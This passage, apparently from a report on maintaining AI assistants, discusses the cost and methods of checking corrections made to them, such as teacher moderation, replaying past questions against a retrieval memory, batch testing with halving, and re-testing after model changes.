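Schools could also adapt moderation, in which a second teacher re-marks a sample of work a colleague has marked to see whether they agree. Each term, two teachers in a department might separately judge the assistant's replies in 30 real conversations. Thirty is too few to detect rare damage, but it would show whether the teachers agree on what a good reply is, which they need to settle before they can test anything else.

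### What the checking costs

If a teacher can judge a short mathematics answer in a minute, 300 answers take five hours. In the mathematics example, the correction repaired 18 answers a week, or about 650 in a 36-week school year, so those five hours would be worthwhile. Longer texts take more time. The nurse practitioners who compared hospital summaries needed 20 minutes for each comparison, so 300 would take 100 hours. If a model could reliably pick out the 15 summaries whose content had changed, comparing only those would take five hours.

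How thoroughly a correction can be tested depends heavily on the channel used to make it. In a retrieval memory, a correction can affect an answer only if the search fetches it. A developer can therefore replay last month's 4,000 questions and list those, perhaps 40, for which the search fetched the new entry. The clinician can read all 40 answers instead of estimating a damage rate for that month. After weight editing or fine-tuning, any of the 4,000 answers may have changed.

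An organisation can also test corrections in batches. If 20 corrections pass 300 tests together, it runs those tests once instead of 20 times. If the batch breaks something, the developer can remove half the corrections, rerun the failed tests and keep halving. This finds a single faulty correction in about five rounds, though it may fail if the damage comes from two corrections acting together.

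Some checking has to continue after release. A retrieval memory can record each use of a new entry, so the clinician can look at the first 20 uses and then a few each month. When the organisation changes the model, it should run all the tests again. Groce and colleagues treated a retrained classifier as a new program and assumed that earlier verdicts no longer applied to it. The old test questions can be reused, but someone has to judge any answer that has changed.

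Testing also takes enough work that some errors aren't worth correcting this way. If an assistant makes a particular mistake twice a year and a clinician reliably catches it, she should probably just fix those two drafts herself.
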